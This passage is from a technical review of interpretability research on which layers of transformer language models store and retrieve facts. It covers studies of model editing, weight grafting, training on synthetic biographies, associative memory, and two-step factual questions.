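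Tracing had little variation in the rewrite score to predict, because the score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of that variation, probably in large part because edits failed at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most when the edit, like tracing, had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with tracing only at the last subject token.

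The last layer is an exception because ROME acts mainly at the last subject token, and no attention follows the final layer's MLP to carry a change from there to the end of the prompt. Edits at layer 25 still have three layers of attention above them. They succeeded even though attention has normally copied most of the information it uses from the subject by then, which suggests that an edit can work through a path the model wouldn't ordinarily use for that fact.

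*LSTMem* (2026) compares editing depths in a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, by restricting edits to the lower, middle or upper third of its 24 layers. Writing new facts into the middle third instead of the lower third improved their recall by 6.3 points for the original wording and 8.5 points for a rephrased one, but did 1.7 points more damage to unrelated facts. Writing into the upper third improved recall by only another 1.7 and 3.6 points and did much more damage. The middle third had the best overall score because it was the best compromise between recall and damage. The experiment didn't measure where the model stored its existing facts, so this score doesn't show that they are in the middle layers.

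### Why an edit can succeed away from the stored fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. If the original layers together add a "German" component of size 10 to the hidden state for Merkel, and the edited MLP adds a "French" component of size 30, attention retrieves mostly "French", whether the edit lies above or below the original layers. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them.

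They find this surprising because earlier work showed that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters should matter. The layer swaps by Lad and colleagues make the result somewhat less surprising, at least for neighbouring middle layers. Later layers may be able to use a new attribute just as easily when it enters a layer or two away from its usual place.

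In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of a hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. Such a patch can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway, creating the illusion that the direction holds the original information.

A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. Let $x = 1$ stand for German and $x = -1$ for French, let the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and let the output be the third unit plus twice the second. In normal runs the third unit alone determines the answer. The first unit varies with the language but has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always zero. Now patch the German run with the French run's value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

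$$(1, 0, 1) \;\rightarrow\; (0, -1, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 1 + 2(-1) = -1$$

The output changes to French even though the third unit, which carries the fact, still has its German value. The patch used the variation in a unit that doesn't affect the output to activate a normally inactive unit that does.

Adding a multiple $c$ of some direction $u$ to an MLP's inner activation adds $cWu$ to its output. A rank-one change to $W$, the kind of edit ROME makes, can add the same vector whenever the subject's key occurs. Makelov and colleagues use this connection to explain why edits can succeed in layers other than those that localisation identifies. An edit may work through a dormant direction in a layer that contributes nothing to recalling the fact in ordinary runs. Some successful edits may instead change the pathway that the model normally uses.

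Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit can succeed at any necessary step in producing the attribute. In their example, the minimal path for Merkel's mother tongue begins with layers 4 and 8. An edit to layer 4 would change the input to layer 8, so it could change the answer even if layer 4 only prepares the state and layer 8 retrieves the language.

Under the overriding explanation, edits can succeed even at layers that a fact doesn't need, whereas the necessary-step explanation gives no reason to expect success there. The high scores across nearly all the tested layers of GPT-J fit overriding better, and the dormant pathway is one way overriding can happen. But nobody has measured minimal paths for those 652 facts. Qwen3 8B would be a good model for a direct comparison, because most of its minimal paths skip at least one layer. If edits worked as well at the skipped layers as at the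 layers on the path, necessity couldn't explain their success.

### Grafting fine-tuned weights into an older model

Editing shows where an experimenter can put a fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, asked where ordinary further training puts one. They fine-tuned a model on new facts and then ran the older, pre-trained version with some of the fine-tuned weights in place. The choice of weights can change from one token to the next. For component $c$ (a particular weight matrix in a particular layer) at token $t$, the model uses

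$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{pre} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\\ \theta_c^{ft} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\end{cases}$$

where the experimenter sets each $\gamma_c(t)$ to 0 or 1. An experimenter can thus use the fine-tuned model while processing "Brad Pitt" and the older one for every other word. Later tokens then read the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights computed at the name. Activation patching would overwrite a state and everything that had accumulated in it, whereas grafting lets the computation continue from the existing state with different weights.

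The four models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL. In the main experiment, the researchers invented 1,000 films and paired real actors as co-stars. They trained each model on ten wordings per film, half of them short articles and half question-and-answer or similar sentences. They tested the models with prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's top five predictions.

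| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and final position | Nearly as good as the fully fine-tuned model |
| First actor's name only | Some facts recovered, apparently most in GPT-2 XL |
| Final position only | Many facts recovered in Gemma and Llama, fewer in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everything except these two | Close to zero in all four models |

Either position can therefore sometimes supply a new fact on its own. When only the name gets fine-tuned weights, the rest of the model has not been trained on the new co-star, so the name's state must contain something specific to the answer, as lookup at the subject predicts. When only the final position gets them, the name's state is computed entirely with weights that were not trained on the fact. That state can identify Brad Pitt, but the weights at the final position must supply the new co-star,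 which fits the identity account.

Gemma scored 53 per cent when only the final position used fine-tuned weights. The score counts the right token if it is anywhere in the model's top five predictions, which makes this route look stronger than a stricter test would. In five randomly chosen examples from this condition, the right token was in the top five four times but came first only once. In one example, the model gave the correct token, "Heather", a probability of 3.5 per cent and a wrong token 92 per cent. Nief and colleagues found the same overall pattern with stricter and looser cut-offs, but each route alone was weaker under the stricter ones.

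To find the components responsible at the final position, the researchers used a known weakness of language models. A model that learns "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with". They trained one version on a single order and another on both orders. Both versions learned the task, but only the second learned the facts in the tested direction.

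They then moved components from the second version into the first at the final position. In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLPs and the matrix that determines what attention heads write, both from the last quarter of the layers, recovered most of the performance. Leaving out the matrix reduced accuracy by 29 per cent in Gemma and 41 per cent in Llama, so the MLPs alone did not account for all of the recovery. The rest of the attention mechanism hardly needed training on the particular facts, provided that it had been trained on the task.

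This is the clearest evidence so far that late layers can store an attribute for a particular subject. The late MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues studied in Pythia mostly promoted the right type of answer, but fine-tuning can evidently make late layers more specific, at least in Gemma and Llama. A model that retrieved Merkel's mother tongue this way could show an early functional plateau without ever writing "German" into her hidden state.

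It is unclear whether models store facts from pre-training in the same way. The training here repeated each invented fact in ten similar wordings over ten passes, far more uniformly than ordinary text does. Gentler training with extra, unrelated text made each route weaker on its own. Each route alone was also weaker when Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty films released after the model, although the two positions together still recovered nearly all the gain. A model may rely on both routes together more often than the experiments with invented films suggest.

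The results don't show at which layer a functional plateau starts either, because the grafts at the name used the fine-tuned weights of all layers at once. Grafting the fine-tuned weights only up to a chosen layer at the name, and none at the final position, would show how early in the network they can supply a new fact. A second graft with only the higher layers could then test whether the middle of the network holds another copy of the fact.

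## Models trained on synthetic facts and questions that need two facts

Nief and colleagues controlled the facts their models learned last, but earlier training had already shaped how the models store facts. Other researchers train small models from scratch on invented facts, so they know every sentence a model has seen. Their experiments help explain why attributes end up at the subject's tokens, but give little evidence about layers. Questions that combine two facts are a better test of the role of layers, because a model that answers in steps can't look up the second fact until it has found the first.

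### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote six sentences about each person, one per attribute, and trained a 12-layer model on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half, whose attributes it could have learned only from the biographies.

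When the training text contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the model reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Varying the training text greatly improved accuracy.

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered | Employer readable just after the name |
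|---|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% | About 2% |
| One wording, shuffled once | 4.4% | 21% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 6% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 70% | 97% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The last column comes from linear probes that predict the first token of the employer's name from the model's last layer. They read the state just before the first attribute, when the model has seen the name and a few words such as "was born on". (The 21 per cent is partly an artefact of shuffling, since in a sixth of those biographies the employer comes first and the words before it already announce an employer.)

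When the facts are always in the same order, the employer follows the birth date, birth city, university and major. These details nearly always identify one person, so the model can predict the employer from them without linking it to the name. Repeatedly shuffling the facts makes this strategy unreliable, because the employer sometimes comes first and the model has only the name to predict it from.

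A second probe read the last layer after a prompt containing only the name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. So in these models, if an attribute can be read from the name alone, the model can usually use it in an answer. For facts that appear in varied wordings, this favours lookup at the subject over the identity account.

Both probes use only the last layer, so they can't distinguish the early-lookup account from the mid-layer account or reveal a decoding plateau. A last-layer probe could in principle detect an attribute that the model added to the hidden state too late for other tokens to use, but the close match between probe results and question accuracy makes this unlikely as a general explanation.

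Varied text about some people can improve a model's answers about others who are described only once. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original group, with one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Ordinary training text describes Angela Merkel in many ways, so her native language should be readable from the hidden state at her name. The celebrity result suggests that the same may be true of an obscure politician, provided that the texts about both are similar in form.

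A model may also attach an attribute to another attribute instead of to the person. Here the city where a person works depends entirely on their employer, and when the employer always came first, the model often predicted the city well only after reading the employer's name. The model may therefore be combining two facts to produce what looks like one stored fact about a person.

### When the recall circuits form

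*How do language models learn facts?* suggests why training puts facts at the name. The researchers trained an 8-layer model on similar biographies, with the full name in every sentence and a new combination of wordings each time. The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned who had which attributes only after this period.

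During this stagnant period, the model learned to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether the lack of this attention pattern had held learning back, the researchers restarted training from the same initial weights but imposed attention patterns from different stages of an already trained copy's training. When the patterns came from after the stagnant period, the new model learned without stagnating. Patterns from very early in training slowed learning even more than untrained ones did, probably because they focused on the words that indicate the type of attribute rather than on the name.

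The proposed reason is that when the model predicts the wrong birthplace, the correction passes backwards through the attention heads that contributed to the prediction. If those heads hardly attend to the name, the MLPs at the name's position receive little of the correction. Once the heads attend to the name, those MLPs can learn the birthplace.

This mechanism also limits how deep in the network the model can learn to store a fact at the subject. The correction reaches only layers below the heads that read the name, because updates above those heads can't affect the answer through them. Training therefore favours storage below those heads, but this is no reason to expect it at layer 3 rather than layer 12.

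Further training on new people quickly damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones, while its attention patterns remained stable. A small MLP with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting on a toy recall task. The researchers conclude that further training mainly damages associations stored in MLPs. This conclusion fits both the early-lookup and the mid-layer accounts.

### Storing pairs in a weight matrix

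A single weight matrix can store many facts at once. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and each output $y$ a random vector $u_y$ of length 1. If $f(x)$ is the correct output for $x$, the matrix

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}$$

stores all the pairs. Multiplying it by one of the inputs gives

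$$We_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x}(e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the correct output, and the rest is interference from the other pairs. In a space of $d$ dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the interference is small. With $N$ pairs, it changes each candidate's score by roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$, while the correct output scores about 1. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix could hold 10,000 pairs with interference of about 0.1. If every input has a different output, the number of pairs can grow nearly in proportion to the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for MLPs.

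They then show two ways a one-layer transformer can recall facts. In the first, the attention heads store the facts. A head maps the subject to a mixture of all its attributes and the relation to a mixture of all its possible answers, and only the right answer appears in both. This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. In the second, attention only copies the subject and relation to the final position, where the MLP maps their sum to the answer, as in the identity account.

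When Nichani and colleagues trained models on synthetic facts, the number of facts stored rose in proportion to the total number of weights, and the models could use attention weights in place of MLP weights to store them. This is evidence against the assumption that facts must be stored in MLPs. But enrichment can't happen in these models, because attention reads the subject's starting vector before any MLP has processed it. The results therefore don't show which arrangement a deeper network would learn.

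Storage capacity also affects how plausible the redundancy account is. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled training that language models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that limit, storing every fact twice would halve the number of different facts a model could hold. By the same estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, so it might have room for some duplicates.

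These small models are better evidence about why facts are stored at certain tokens than about which layers of a large model hold them. Large models are also trained on next-token prediction, which produces both the effect of varied text and the way corrections reach the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite a later study that confirmed their results in Llama-7B. But an 8-layer network can't have a fifteen-layer functional plateau, and its early and middle layers are hardly distinct. The attributes in its training data are also evenly distributed and mostly independent, whereas a web-trained model can often predict a person's language from their country or name.

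### Why a second lookup tests depth

To answer step by step, a model given the prompt "The capital of the country where Astrid Lindgren was born is" has to find Sweden, known as the bridge entity, and then look up Sweden's capital.

In the simpler prompt "The capital of Sweden is", the token "Sweden" passes through every layer, so any of them can add "Stockholm". In the longer prompt, nothing in the network represents Sweden until the model has retrieved Lindgren's birthplace. If that happens at layer 9, the layers below have already run and can't supply Sweden's capital. The model can still retrieve it if a layer above 9 also stores it.

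The second lookup should usually fail under a strict version of the early-lookup account, in which facts are stored only in the first several layers. Under the mid-layer account, it can succeed if the bridge appears early enough. It can also succeed under the identity account, because the components that supply the attribute work in late layers. Under the redundancy account, a second copy of the fact in higher layers can take over, and the deeper paths that Hochman and colleagues found in LLaMA and Qwen could play this role.

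Answering the two-fact question correctly doesn't prove that the model stores Sweden's capital twice. A single copy in the upper layers could serve both prompts. A second copy is necessary only if the model normally looks up the capital in layers below the point where the longer prompt produces "Sweden". The model may also have learned a direct association between Lindgren and Stockholm, which would make the intermediate step through Sweden unnecessary.

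### Feeding a late state back into an early layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six models on two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude the most obvious shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer". They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which a model could name Lennon from the hidden state at "Imagine", and the first at which it could name Ono from the hidden state at "is".

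The table gives the average of these layers for questions the models answered correctly. The last column covers questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the final position | Errors that feeding back could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
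| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

In every model, the bridge became readable at the subject at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer did at the final position. Biran and colleagues conclude that lower layers find the bridge and higher layers then supply the answer, so both must be able to retrieve facts. If so, the successful cases are evidence against the strict view that models look up facts only in early layers.

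The layer numbers are approximate, because the layers above a Patchscopes insertion may themselves produce the name Lennon. The averages also exclude the many states from which the decoder could name neither person. For LLaMA 3 8B, the decoder found the bridge at the subject in only 46 per cent of correctly answered questions.

To test whether the second lookup starts too late, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a higher layer and inserted it at the same token in a lower layer of a second run, a method they call back-patching. A state that already represents Lennon thus gets another chance to pass through the layers that could add his spouse. Depending on the model and the token, this corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the errors. (The table gives the results for the final position.)

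These rates assume the best choice of layers for each question. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some corrections may be accidental. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical until someone can choose the layers in advance. Choosing one pair on a separate set of questions, and comparing its results with those from inserting states from unrelated prompts, would give a better estimate.

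Even if the gain from back-patching is real, it may come from facts that the lower layers store and the upper ones lack, or simply from more processing. Back-patching provides both access to the lower layers and extra processing, so the gain doesn't show which one helps. Evidence is also mixed on whether models fail because they find the bridge too late. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones, by 3 layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers.

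Biran and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pathway in a small transformer trained on synthetic data until it "grokked", that is, began to generalise long after it had memorised its training examples. This is evidence that a model can learn to answer in steps across layers, but it doesn't show whether a large model keeps second copies of its facts in the upper layers.

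### Back attention

A harder word order separates the two steps by position. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) used prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The state at "Mozart" can't draw on either relation, because both come later. The model can find his mother, Maria, only at the token "mother" or after it, and must then find her spouse, Leopold.

Yu and colleagues scored each component of Llama 2 7B by how much its output $v$ raises the log-probability of an answer $s$ when added to the current state $h$:

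$$\log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

The researchers traced the contributions of lower layers through the attention components that these layers activate. For single facts, they found that layers 7 to 20 mostly add general features of a person, while layers 20 to 31 combine those features with the relation to produce the answer. The second step happens at the relation and final positions.

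They argue that Mozart's state contains both parents' names and that later positions select the right one. When they compared the two names' scores, Mozart's state didn't favour the correct name, but states at later positions did. However, we would also expect equal scores if Mozart's state contained neither name and only identified him. The result is therefore compatible with both lookup at the subject followed by selection and the identity account.

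On 568 two-step questions about people, the model preferred the right answer (Leopold in this example) in 52.3 per cent of cases and the bridge (Maria) in 42.4 per cent. When the model chose the bridge, the final position drew more heavily on the token "mother". Yu and colleagues explain that attention picks up Maria at that token at about layer 28. The remaining layers raise Leopold's score, but they raise Maria's more.

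This supports part of the argument in *Hopping Too Late*, since the bridge appears only after most of the useful layers have run. It also suggests that the top layers hold some of what the second step requires. That could be a stored link between Maria and Leopold, or only a way of selecting him from features that lower layers already supplied.

Back attention addresses the delay by changing the architecture so that lower layers can attend to higher-layer states from other positions. Maria's state can then reach layers that normally run before the model has identified her. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer trained with back attention matched the accuracy of a two-layer one. Yu and colleagues also report gains on five reasoning datasets after adding it to four existing language models. As with back-patching, the model gains extra processing as well as renewed access to the lower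 layers. The arithmetic result shows that the extra processing can help even when the task doesn't require stored facts about people.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Using the second step to locate facts assumes that the model finds the bridge entity first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that need two, three or four facts, again with Patchscopes, and often found the final answer in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity.

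| Facts needed, Llama 3 8B | Questions with both entities readable | Final answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% |

For questions needing four facts, the answer was readable at the final position at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge was readable at the subject, at layer 5.61. For questions needing two facts, the averages are in the expected order, with the bridge at layer 4.61 and the answer at layer 10.11, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. However, the order is reversed in more than a third of the individual two-fact questions.

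Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls likely answers from the accumulated words of the question, without first finding each bridge entity. Attention in deeper layers then selects among these candidates. Their proposal fits the redundancy account best, because several routes can contribute to one answer. It also weakens the argument that two-step questions show facts are stored in the upper layers. If the model can reach "Stockholm" without first finding "Sweden", a correct answer doesn't show that it looked up Sweden's capital above layer 9.

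Some of the apparent inversions may come from the decoder. Patchscopes often produces common countries or cities when given a state from a low layer, and one of these may happen to match the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90 per cent of outputs least similar to the question. On questions that need four facts, the answer still came before the first bridge on average in Llama 3 8B, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. In GPT-J, the first bridge came before the answer on average even with four facts.

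An answer that can be decoded early may have little influence on what the model writes. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting states from a run with a corrupted subject into an otherwise normal run and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. Replacing low-layer states at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing those at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. The inversion is clearest in Llama 3 8B, whose answers depend less on those last-token states, so the model may still rely mainly on what it retrieves at the subject even when a decoder can already find the answer at the end of the prompt.
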